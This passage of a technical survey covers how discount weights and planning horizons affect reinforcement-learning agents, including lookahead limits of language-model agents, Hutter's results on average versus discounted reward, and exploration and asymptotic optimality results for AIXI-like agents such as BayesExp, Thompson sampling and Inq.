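The trade-off appears in their experiments. In 1,000 random environments evaluated with a discount factor of 0.99, the best discount factor for planning averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. They also ran a tree search with an accurate simulator on RockSample, a standard test problem. The only errors came from sampling too few futures, yet an intermediate depth always did best, and that depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

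Later work on planning with learned models found similar results. In *POMRL* (2022), the best horizon lengthens as the agent gets more samples or a better prior. *HaM-World* (2026) reports that the best search depth on four control tasks lay between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% lower than at the system's usual depth of 6. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Xiao, Wu and colleagues vary the horizon by state, so that the agent looks further ahead where its model has been accurate.

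### What a lower discount factor does to the estimates

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, call the deliberate use of a lower factor discount regularisation. They study temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimated value $V(s)$ of a state towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With $\gamma_e$ for the correct factor, the size of the correction is

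$$r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma_e}\left[\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}\, r + \gamma_e V(s') - V(s) - \frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{\gamma}\,V(s)\right]$$

Apart from a rescaling of the reward and the step size, this correction equals the one for the right discount factor plus a term that pulls every estimate towards zero. Statisticians use the same kind of penalty to stop a model from fitting noise. In the experiments, it helped most when data were scarce, when they were spread evenly over the states, and when the agent moved slowly through its environment.

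*Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) explains why uneven data are a problem. It proves that planning with $(1-\varepsilon)\gamma$ gives the same optimal policy as keeping $\gamma$ and mixing a share $\varepsilon$ of one fixed distribution into the predicted next-state distribution for every state and action. The mixed-in part adds the same constant to the value of every choice, so it can't affect which choice is best.

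Planning with a lower discount factor is like adding imaginary observations in proportion to the real ones. If the correct factor is 0.99 and the agent plans with 0.9, an action with 1,000 real observations gets 100 imaginary ones, while an action with 10 gets only 1. The correction is therefore heaviest where the agent already has good evidence. Rathnam and colleagues instead set its strength separately for each state and action, and report better policies when the data is spread unevenly across them.

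Poor perception can also favour a short horizon. Lefebvre and Durand took 10,000 random environments with ten states and merged the states into fewer and fewer distinct observations. As the number of observations fell, the discount factor above which the best policy stops changing tended to fall too, and with only one observation, $\gamma = 0$ was enough. The agent's policy in these environments used only its latest observation, whereas AIXI uses its whole history. Lefebvre and Durand then trained 150 agents to balance a pole on a cart. The longest horizon did best with perfect sensors, but a shorter one could do better with moderate sensor noise, and no agent learned the task with heavy noise.

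AIXI also has less to gain from a short horizon because it doesn't act on a single estimated model. It averages over all the environments that fit its experience, and by its own beliefs a lower planning factor can only reduce its expected reward. In the example with the doors, an agent whose prior allowed for lucky streaks might take the 0.5 without changing $\gamma$. A short horizon does help an approximation of AIXI that samples too few futures.

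### Step-by-step choice in language-model agents

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of limited lookahead to agents built on language models. They model step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which scores each available action and takes the one with the highest score. The score may carry no information about later consequences. In their simplest example, the action with the higher score leads to no reward, while the other leads to a reward of $M$ one step later. The greedy agent gets 0 instead of $M$, and since $M$ can be any size, its loss is unbounded.

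Beam search, which keeps the $B$ highest-scoring partial plans instead of one, fails if $B+1$ bad actions all score higher than the good one. The agent discards the good plan at the first step, before it sees the reward. It would solve both examples if it counted one more reward on each path.

Any fixed lookahead has the same weakness with a later reward. Wang and colleagues build a chain of decisions for an agent that counts $k$ rewards. At each decision, the good and the bad action both pay nothing for $k$ steps, and then the good one pays $R_{\max}$. The agent sees a tie, and its misleading score breaks the tie in favour of the bad action. Over $T$ steps it loses

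$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor\frac{T-1}{k+1}\right\rfloor$$

With $T = 100$, that is 24 rewards for $k = 3$ and still 9 for $k = 10$.

In another test of the same policies, an agent answered questions by following links through a database. Each database contained a path to the answer, and the agent could see every available link. The test also included traps, which were links constructed to have a high immediate score but lead away from the answer.

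| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| Tree search (FLARE) | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The researchers' own method, FLARE, simulates three steps ahead by default, uses a language model to compare whole simulated paths, and replans after each action. When the researchers forced a correct first step, the methods they compared did equally well, and when they forced a first step into a trap, all of them failed. This is good evidence that the early choice caused most of the damage. The exact rates are weak evidence about current agents, because the models tested, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, date from 2024.

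The proofs also depend on a score that doesn't include future consequences. If the score were an accurate estimate of long-run value, taking the highest-scoring action at every step would be optimal without any search. Training can bring a model somewhat closer to this. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a prompted agent succeeded 61.3% of the time without lookahead and 77.8% with FLARE. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4%, although Wang and colleagues say it has only partial lookahead.

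## Average reward compared with discounted value

A designer can judge an agent by the reward it has already earned or by the reward it is going to earn. The average reward over the first $m$ steps measures past performance:

$$U_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t$$

The normalised discounted value $V_k$, the weighted average of the rewards from step $k$ on, measures future prospects.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at each of its first 1,000 steps and 0 afterwards. After step 1,000 its average reward is 1, but its discounted value from step 1,001 on is 0. The average then falls slowly towards 0 and is still 0.1 at step 10,000.

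Average reward has no discount weights, so the designer has no horizon to choose. It is a poor goal for an agent, because wasting any finite number of steps need not lower the long-run average. But it is useful for checking what a discounted agent achieves in the long run.

In his 2006 paper, Hutter shows that if $U_m$ has a limit as $m$ grows and $V_k$ has a limit as $k$ grows, the two limits are equal. This holds for any sequence of bounded rewards and any weights that have a finite sum and never increase.

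One limit can exist without the other, however. Whether this can happen depends on how the quasi-horizon $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$ compares with the agent's age $k$:

- If the quasi-horizon is always at least $ck$ for some constant $c > 0$, then whenever the average has a limit, the discounted value has the same limit.
- If the quasi-horizon is always at most $Ck$ for some constant $C$, then whenever the discounted value has a limit, the average has the same limit.

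Geometric weights meet only the second condition, because their quasi-horizon is constant. Near-harmonic weights, with a quasi-horizon of about $k \ln k$, meet only the first. Power weights meet both. Hutter also proves that neither condition can be weakened. For any non-increasing weights that fail one of them, he constructs a sequence of 0s and 1s for which the corresponding implication is false.

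### Three reward sequences

In each of these sequences, runs of 1s alternate with runs of 0s, starting with a 1. The table gives the long-run behaviour of the average and of the discounted value under three kinds of weights.

| Lengths of the runs | Average | Geometric, $\gamma = 0.95$ | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1/2 | Alternates between 0.513 and 0.487 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
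| 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | Swings between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings between 0 and 1 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

The first sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. Under geometric weights, its discounted value at an odd step is

$$(1-\gamma)(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \cdots) = \frac{1}{1+\gamma}$$

and at an even step it is $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the present reward always has 5% of the remaining weight, so it always makes a difference whether that reward is 1 or 0. Under quadratic weights the present reward's share is $1/(k+1)$, which shrinks to zero, and the value settles at 1/2.

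In the second sequence, each run is one step longer than the last. After ten runs of 1s and ten runs of 0s, the agent has a total reward of 100 in 210 steps, an average of 0.476, and the average approaches 1/2 as the sequence continues. But the runs eventually become much longer than a geometric agent's horizon. Once runs exceed 100 steps, an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ has a value above 0.99 at the start of a run of 1s and below 0.01 at the start of a run of 0s. A quadratic agent's horizon covers more and more runs as the agent ages. Its value is about 0.53 at step 172, the start of a run of 19 1s, and about 0.47 at step 191, the start of the next run of 0s. Its values at the starts of both kinds of run tend to 1/2 as the sequence continues.

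The third sequence, whose runs double in length, is the pay of job A from the discussion of infinite horizons, so its average never settles. Quadratic weights don't help, because a run that starts at step $k$ ends just before step $2k$ and therefore always contains half the remaining weight. At the start of a paid run, the value is

$$\frac12 + \frac18 + \frac1{32} + \cdots = \frac23$$

and at the start of an unpaid run it is 1/3.

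With near-harmonic weights, the value does converge. Their tail sum is about $1/\ln k$, so a run that starts at step $2^j$ contains only about $1/(j+1)$ of the remaining weight. As $j$ grows, the value averages over more runs and slowly approaches 1/2. At the start of a run around step one million, it is still 0.01 away from 1/2.

### Why the horizon has to keep pace with age

The proof that a limit of the average gives a limit of the discounted value treats $V_k$ as a mixture of plain sums over windows of different lengths:

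$$V_k = \frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\sum_{j=k}^{\infty}(\gamma_j - \gamma_{j+1})\,(r_k + \cdots + r_j)$$

Each sum $r_k + \cdots + r_j$ equals $jU_j - (k-1)U_{k-1}$, the total up to step $j$ minus the total before step $k$. If every average from step $k-1$ on is within $\varepsilon$ of a limit $u$, adding up the errors gives

$$|V_k - u| \leq \left(1 + 2(k-1)\frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_k}\right)\varepsilon$$

Under quadratic weights, the factor in brackets is always below 3, so $V_k$ converges along with the average. Under geometric weights with $\gamma = 0.95$, the factor is about 101 at step 1,000 and keeps growing. An error of 0.01 in an average over 1,000 steps is an error of 10 in the total reward, which could substantially change the value for an agent that effectively considers only the next 20 steps.

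For example, suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 on each step of a 14-step run starting at each of steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, and 0 on all other steps. Its average reward tends to 0. Yet the geometric agent's value is above 1/2 at the start of every run, because the next 14 steps carry just over half its remaining discount weight.

The proof in the other direction expresses an average as a mixture of discounted values. It fails when the horizon grows too fast, because a period that takes up half the agent's life can then have almost no effect on the discounted value. Suppose the agent earns 1 from step $10^{n^2}$ until its age has doubled, for $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, and otherwise earns 0. The average is above 1/2 at the end of every rewarded period and close to 0 just before the next one starts. Under near-harmonic weights, the period that starts at step $10^9$ contains only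 3% of the remaining weight and later periods contain less, so the discounted value tends to 0.

Linear growth of the horizon is therefore the boundary between the two cases. For the average of a sequence of 0s and 1s to converge, the runs around step $k$ must become short compared with $k$. The discounted value converges only if those runs become short compared with the horizon, which is the same condition when the horizon is proportional to $k$.

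Slower horizon growth is enough for some sequences. The discounted value of the alternating sequence converges under any non-increasing weights whose quasi-horizon grows without limit. In the second sequence, the runs around step $k$ are about $\sqrt{2k}$ steps long, so the horizon must grow faster than $\sqrt{k}$. Under Leike's intermediate weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, the horizon grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$, and the value keeps swinging between about 0.33 and 0.67.

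Some weights meet neither condition. Hutter builds an example by switching between geometric and near-harmonic stretches, so that the quasi-horizon is sometimes far below the agent's age and sometimes far above it. The two limits are still equal if both exist, because at infinitely many steps the quasi-horizon is long enough for the first proof to work, and so the discounted value gets arbitrarily close to the limit of the average.

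The weights must not increase, because the mixture would then contain negative terms. For example, if the weight is zero at every odd step and the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., the discounted value is always 0 while the average tends to 1/2. Making the weights smoother does not guarantee that the two limits agree. Hutter's weights $[2 + \cos(\pi\sqrt{2k})]/k^2$ change very little from one late step to the next, but they oscillate slowly in step with the runs of the second sequence, so the discounted value tends to $1/2 - 1/\pi \approx 0.18$ instead of 1/2.

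### What this says for power weights

Under power weights, the discounted value converges exactly when the average reward does, and to the same limit. If either converges, the value an old agent assigns to its future rewards is therefore close to the average reward it has received over its lifetime. Hutter uses this as a further argument for quadratic discounting.

The argument supports linear growth in general rather than the exponent 2 in particular, since $t^{-1.1}$ and $t^{-3}$ have the same property. The error bounds in Hutter's proofs give a weak reason to avoid extreme exponents. With an exponent of 1.1, an error in the average grows by a factor of at most about 1.2 when it carries over to the discounted value, but the bound for an error carried from the discounted value to the average is about 41. With an exponent of 2, the two factors are about 3 and 5. The argument also applies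 only in the limit, so it doesn't address the impatience of a young agent with power weights.

Geometric discounting can recover the average too, but only if $\gamma$ changes. *A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control* (Oliu Barton and Vigeral, 2010) recounts that G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proved the relevant theorem in 1914. For any bounded reward sequence, counted from step 1, the normalised discounted value has a limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1 exactly when the average has a limit, and the two limits are equal. For the alternating sequence, the discounted value $1/(1+\gamma)$ tends to 1/2, which is the limit of the average. But an agent that raised $\gamma$ as it aged would be time-inconsistent, unlike one with power weights.

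When the average reward has no limit, the discounted value can also keep swinging as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but over a narrower range. *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) gives a sequence whose rewards are 0 from each factorial $n!$ until just before $2 \cdot n!$, and 1 otherwise. Its average keeps swinging between 1/2 and 1, while its discounted value swings between 3/4 and 1.

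### From reward sequences to policies

Hutter's theorem compares two measures of the same reward sequence. It doesn't show that the policy with the highest discounted value also has the highest average. On the staircase, for instance, both limits are 0 for every policy, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer stopping at one step over another.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a repeated choice between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one. Suppose the agent can take 1 now or receive 2 four steps later, and that either way it faces the same choice again after five steps. Always taking the 1 gives an average of 0.2 per step, and always waiting gives 0.4. A geometric agent waits only if $2\gamma^4 > 1$, which requires $\gamma$ above about 0.84, and with a lower $\gamma$ it always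 takes the 1.

Naik and colleagues show that if a policy visits states with stable long-run frequencies, the average of its normalised discounted value over those states equals its average reward for any $\gamma$. In the alternating sequence, the two geometric values, 0.513 and 0.487, average to 1/2. But a discounting agent picks the action with the highest value from its present state, which need not maximise the average over all the states it will visit.

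With finitely many states and actions, a high enough $\gamma$ solves this problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that every such environment has a threshold below 1, and that when $\gamma$ is above it, any policy that is optimal for the discounted value also has the highest possible average reward. The converse is false, since a policy can lose reward early on and still have the best average. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) gives a related result for finite two-player games, where the normalised discounted value tends to the long-run average payoff as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

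The threshold depends on how long rewards take to arrive after an action. If the cycle lasts 50 steps and the larger reward comes at the end, the threshold rises from 0.84 to 0.986. Naik and colleagues point out that a learning agent doesn't know this delay in advance, and recommend maximising the average directly in tasks that never end. A quadratic agent doesn't need to know the delay in this example. In the five-step version, it takes the reward of 1 at steps 1 and 6, but from step 11 on it always waits for the reward of 2, so its long-run average is 0.4.

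AIXI's environments can have infinitely many states, and there may then be no threshold. Suppose a worker can work once, for any number of days $n$, and then has $n$ paid days off at 1 per day and nothing afterwards. (This adapts part of a larger example by Renault (2013), in *General limit value in Dynamic Programming*.) Every policy has a long-run average of 0 and a discounted value that tends to 0, as Hutter's theorem requires. But the best achievable values depend on the measure:

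| Measure | Best number of days to work | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Average over a lifetime of $m$ days | $m/2$ | 1/2 |
| Geometric, with $\gamma$ close to 1 | About $0.69/(1-\gamma)$ | 1/4 |
| Quadratic, starting at a large age $k$ | About $0.71k$ | About 0.17 |

Under geometric weights, working for $n$ days is worth $\gamma^n - \gamma^{2n}$, which has a maximum of 1/4 when $\gamma^n = 1/2$. Raising $\gamma$ lengthens the best period of work but doesn't change this maximum, so the best geometric value never approaches the best average.

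Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin discovered in 1992 that the two limits can differ in this way. Sorin, Venel and Vigeral (2010) describe Lehrer and Sorin's example in *Asymptotic Properties of Optimal Trajectories in Dynamic Programming*. In it, the best plan for $2n$ steps also earns nothing for the first $n$ steps and then 1 at each of the next $n$.

Lehrer and Sorin also found a condition that rules this out. If the best average reward converges at a common rate from every starting state, the best geometric value converges to the same limit, and the converse also holds. Sorin and colleagues add that near-optimal plans for long lifetimes then earn reward at a roughly even pace, so the reward cannot all come in the second half.

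Renault extends part of this result to more general weights. For non-increasing weights, he requires the present reward's share of the remaining weight to shrink to zero, or equivalently the quasi-horizon to grow without limit. If the best values then converge at a common rate from every state, their limit doesn't depend on which such weights the agent uses. In the worker's environment, there is no common rate. A worker who has just finished $n$ days of work will earn 1 on each of the next $n$ days, but has a long-run average of 0. However long the horizon, a worker who has put in enough days will have a value close to 1 over that horizon.

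## Exploration and long-run optimality

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to give up some reward now to find out how to earn more later. Its discount weights determine how much reward it will give up, and so whether it ever learns to act well.

### The price of information

The simplest case is a two-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of two arms. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability, either 0.8 (B is good) or 0.2 (B is bad), and 0 otherwise. The agent starts out thinking that B is equally likely to be good or bad. Each success on B multiplies the odds that B is good by 4, and each failure divides them by 4.

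Suppose the odds are $o$, and the agent considers pulling B until it has had one more failure than successes, counting from now, and then switching to A for good. Compared with A, each pull of B gains 0.3 on average if B is good and loses 0.3 if it is bad. If the agent makes $T$ pulls, the average of $\gamma^T$ is $\varphi$ if B is good and $4\varphi$ if it is bad, where

$$\varphi = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 0.64\gamma^2}}{1.6\gamma}$$

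B is therefore worth pulling exactly when $o\,(1-\varphi) > 1 - 4\varphi$.

For $\gamma = 0.95$, this means $o$ must be above about 0.10. The agent keeps pulling B when failures are one ahead of successes, which makes the odds 1/4, but gives up when they are two ahead, which makes the odds 1/16. After that it learns nothing more about B, and its horizon stays the same, so it never goes back. If B is good, failures get two ahead at some point with probability 1/16. The agent then earns 0.5 per step forever instead of 0.8.

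| $\gamma$ | Lead of failures at which the agent gives up on B | Chance of giving up if B is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 2 | 6.25% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.1% |

The probability of this mistake is positive for every $\gamma < 1$. The agent can make it without reasoning badly, because by its own beliefs and discount weights, another pull of B would lose more reward than the information is worth.

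Exploring for $n$ steps puts at risk the share of the remaining discount weight that falls on those steps. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.95$, this share is 40% for 10 steps, whatever the agent's age. Under quadratic discounting it is $n/(k+n)$ at step $k$, which for 10 steps is 91% at step 1 but only 1% at step 1,000. A quadratic agent that has given up on B therefore tries it again later, when exploring puts less of the remaining weight at risk. If B is good, successes eventually take a permanent lead, and the agent settles on the better arm.

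### Self-optimising agents

Hutter proved a general version of this in his 2002 paper. It concerns Markov decision processes, where the next percept depends only on the latest percept (called the state) and the action. Hutter calls such a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. Bandits are a special case.

Hutter calls an agent self-optimising if its value converges to that of an agent that knew the true process from the start. A Bayesian agent has this property for any finite or countable class of ergodic processes if it gives each process some prior weight, the discount weights $\gamma_k$ have a finite sum, and $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k$ tends to 1. Power weights meet both discount conditions, but geometric weights do not, because their ratio is always $\gamma$.

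The proof compares the Bayesian agent with a cruder one. At step $k$, the crude policy $\pi_k$ ignores everything that happened before, acts at random for $\Delta$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities to within about $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$, and then follows the best plan for those estimates. Because the effective horizon grows, $\Delta$ can grow too while using up a vanishing share of the weight. The shortfall of $\pi_k$ therefore goes to zero in every process $\nu$ in the class. The Bayesian agent maximises the weighted average of values over the class, so it does at least as well as $\pi_k$ on that average:

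$$w_k^{\mu}\left(V^*_{\mu} - V^{\xi}_{\mu}\right) \leq \sum_{\nu} w_k^{\nu}\left(V^*_{\nu} - V^{\pi_k}_{\nu}\right) \to 0$$

Here $V^*_\mu$ is the best achievable value in the true process $\mu$, $V^\xi_\mu$ is the Bayesian agent's value there, and $w_k^\nu$ is the weight the agent gives to $\nu$ at step $k$. With probability 1 the weight of $\mu$ stays above some positive number, so the Bayesian agent's own shortfall also goes to zero. An agent could not follow the policies $\pi_k$ in turn, because each restarts the exploration and the agent would never get to use what it learnt.

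A similar argument applies to an agent with a known lifetime $m$ and no discounting. If it explores at random for $m^{2/3}$ steps, the exploration and the remaining errors in its estimates each reduce its average reward by an amount of order $m^{-1/3}$. For a million steps, that means 10,000 steps of exploration and a loss of around 1%, up to constants that depend on the process.

Ergodicity matters because it lets the agent recover from its experiments. Suppose that staying in a room gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and going through a one-way door gives a reward of 1 per step forever in one environment and 0 in another. A policy that goes through the door when a share $s$ of the discount weight remains falls short of the best value by $(1-s)/2$ in the first environment and by $s/2$ in the second. These shortfalls add up to 1/2, so no policy can come close to the best value in both environments,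 however long its horizon.

The growing horizon also matters because, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a bad prior can lock a Bayesian agent with a bounded horizon into a poor policy, even in ergodic processes with finitely many states.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

AIXI's environments need not be ergodic or have states that recur. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards for this wider setting. Let $h_{<t}$ be the history that policy $\pi$ has produced in environment $\mu$ before step $t$, and let its shortfall be

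$$\delta_t = V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$$

The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if $\delta_t \to 0$ in every $\mu$ in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average shortfall goes to zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \delta_t \to 0$$

When the policy or environment is random, the limit has to hold with probability 1. A policy whose shortfall is 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 at all other steps, is weakly but not strongly optimal. By step 10,000 it has fallen short 100 times, so its average shortfall is 0.01.

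Both standards compare the agent with the best it could still do from where it is. An agent that goes through the door and finds no reward there counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better. Lattimore and Hutter think this problem is unavoidable for learning agents in environments with traps.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) showed that AIXI can be suboptimal, and extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any fixed prior. *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (Orseau, 2013) developed the result further. Leike's thesis gives the following proof.

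In environment $\mu$, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other, exploratory action starts a stretch with no reward. A stretch that starts at step $t$ lasts until only a fraction $1/t$ of the discount weight remaining at step $t$ is left.

1. Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often. Its true value at the start of each stretch would be at most $1/t$, which goes to zero. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, so its estimate would go to zero as well.
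2. But the true environment never loses weight in AIXI's beliefs, since it is deterministic and always predicts correctly. If its prior weight is $w_\mu$, AIXI can always expect at least $w_\mu/2$ by sticking to the safe action. This contradicts the first step, so AIXI must explore for the last time at some point.
3. Now take an environment that is the same as $\mu$ until after that last exploration, but in which the exploratory action then leads to a reward of 1 for ever. AIXI sees the same percepts and acts the same way. Its value is 0.5 when it could be 1, at every later step, so it isn't even weakly optimal.

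Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The length of the stretch depends on the agent's horizon, so the environment is computable only if the horizon is. The argument therefore doesn't directly cover the universal discount $2^{-K(t)}$.

Orseau argues that AIXI's behaviour is "still the most rational one". This is plausible if rationality means maximising expected value under one's own beliefs, as the bandit agent does when it gives up on arm B. But an agent then has to explore more than its own expected value justifies to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

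### What a deterministic agent cannot achieve

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether some other agent could do better than AIXI. They proved three impossibility results for deterministic policies in deterministic computable environments.

First, no such policy is strongly optimal if the discount function is computable. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0, and let $\gamma = 0.95$. Going down six times in a row lowers the normalised value by about 0.13. A strongly optimal agent can't keep losing this much, so after some step $T$ it never goes down six times in a row again. A second environment is identical until the agent goes down six times in a row after step $T$, at which point the sixth "down" and every later one give a reward of 1. The agent never discovers this, so its value stays at 0.5 or less, while always going down would have a value of at least $0.95^5 \approx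 0.77$.

Second, no computable policy is even weakly optimal. If a program computes the agent's actions, a computable environment can run that program to predict each action and give a reward of 1 only if the agent takes a different one. The agent receives no reward in this environment, although a reward of 1 is available at every step.

The third result depends on the discount function. With the quadratic weights $1/(t(t+1))$, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. The proof resembles the first one, but "down" pays 0.25 and the agent has to go down at every step from $t$ to $2t$ before it can get the reward of 1. Each such run makes up half of the agent's steps so far and lowers its average value by at least 1/64, so a weakly optimal agent can make only finitely many of them. If the reward becomes available after the last run, the agent's value stays at 0.5 or less,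 while always going down would be worth at least 5/8.

Under geometric discounting, the run that unlocks the reward has a fixed length. An agent can keep making such runs at longer and longer intervals, so that the fraction of its time spent on them tends to zero.

### Exploring in bursts

Lattimore and Hutter use this idea to construct a weakly optimal agent under geometric discounting. The agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts on the first one that fits its history. At each step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it begins a burst of about $\log t$ random actions.

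With natural logarithms, the agent takes roughly 100 random actions in about 14 bursts during its first million steps, so exploration hardly affects its average. But the bursts never stop, and they eventually become longer than any fixed horizon. If the agent's current model keeps leading to poor choices, some burst will eventually happen to follow the better plan and reveal the error. The agent then moves to the next environment that fits. It can do this only finitely many times, because the true environment is on the list and experience never rules it out.

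The agent may take an extremely long time to learn. Suppose it has two actions and only one sequence of 14 actions would reveal the error. Each sufficiently long exploration burst has a 1 in 16,384 chance of producing that sequence. The agent needs more than $10^{7000}$ steps to make 16,384 bursts.

This construction uses random numbers, but Lattimore and Hutter say that fixed sequences with the right statistical properties can replace them, so a deterministic agent can be weakly optimal too. That agent is still incomputable, as their second result implies.

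Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give the general condition for weak optimality, which comes from Lattimore's 2013 thesis. For every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the effective horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age:

$$\frac{H_t(\varepsilon)}{t} \to 0$$

Geometric weights meet this condition, but power weights do not. The intermediate weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ also meet it, because their horizon grows in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$. For an agent that is one million steps old, exploring for one effective horizon takes 14 steps with $\gamma = 0.95$, about 1,400 steps with the intermediate weights, and a million steps with quadratic weights.

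Lattimore's agent BayesExp shows that the condition is sufficient. If it could expect to learn more than a threshold amount $\varepsilon_t$ about its environment within its effective horizon, it follows the most informative plan for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. Otherwise it takes one step of the plan with the highest expected reward. The threshold falls slowly enough that exploration takes up a vanishing share of the agent's life. Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable version, so a program can at least approximate a weakly optimal agent.

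Leike stresses in his thesis that the condition is necessary only for deterministic policies. A stochastic policy can meet a different standard even with power weights.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a simple way to randomise: the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike's thesis proves that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment in any countable class that contains the true one, a property called optimality in mean. Unlike the result for BayesExp, this result requires no limit on how fast the horizon grows.

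The agent may draw an environment that offers more reward than the true one can give. It then gets less reward than it expected and learns that the drawn environment is wrong. If the drawn environment offers too little reward, following its best policy may teach the agent nothing. But the agent also keeps drawing environments whose best policy does well in the true one, and the rewards it then gets are evidence against the pessimistic environments. The full proof for random environments uses a different, statistical argument.

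Optimality in mean doesn't imply weak optimality. Suppose that for each $n$, an agent explores for the whole period from step $2^n$ to step $2^{n+1}$ with probability $1/n$, and otherwise acts optimally. The chance that it is exploring is about 5% around step one million and goes to zero over time. But the agent will almost certainly explore in infinitely many of these periods, and each period makes up half of the agent's life by the time it ends, so the agent's average shortfall doesn't converge to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike proves optimality in mean and leaves weak optimality open.

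Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent sticks to each sampled plan for a whole horizon. In Leike's counterexample, the safe action gives a reward of 0.5, and to explore, the agent must take two unrewarded actions in a row. After the first, the best choice is to turn back, but the agent follows its sampled plan and goes on. Under geometric discounting, it loses at least $(\gamma - \gamma^2)/2$ of value each time, and this happens infinitely often.

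The thesis also considers regret, the difference between the total undiscounted reward the best policy would have earned over $m$ steps and what the agent earned. Regret per step goes to zero under Thompson sampling if the environment is recoverable, meaning that past mistakes eventually make no difference to the best value the agent can expect. The result also requires that the weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, a condition that power weights fail.

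Geometric weights meet this condition, but they make recoverability hard to satisfy. If undoing a mistake always takes 10 steps without reward and $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent loses 40% of the remaining weight at any age. With the intermediate weights, it loses only about 0.5% at step one million, and the loss goes to zero as the agent ages.

An agent that does better in the long run can lose much more reward early on. Leike gives the example of a bandit with one arm that gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$ and $n$ other arms, of which one gives 1 and the rest give 0. Let $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.95$. The Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the $1-\varepsilon$ arm and loses 0.01 per step compared with the best arm. An agent that uses Thompson sampling and resamples at every step tries about 50 of the other arms before it finds the best one, and loses a total of about 50. The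 Bayes-optimal agent takes 5,000 steps to lose as much.

### A strongly optimal agent

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its effective horizon is bounded. Geometric discounting meets this condition.

At each step, Inq considers "expeditions", which are plans of $m$ steps that it expects to teach it the most about its environment. It measures what it learns by how far its beliefs would move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For each length $m$ and each $k$ from 0 to $m-1$, it takes the next action of the expedition that started $k$ steps ago with probability

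$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta \cdot \text{expected information gain}\right\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. The rest of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. The second makes exploration less likely as there is less to learn. Because its prior has finite entropy, Inq can gain only a finite amount of information, so its probability of exploring goes to zero. Eventually even the most informative expeditions would give it almost no information, so it can accurately predict the results of any plan of a given length. With a bounded horizon, this is enough to choose nearly optimal actions.

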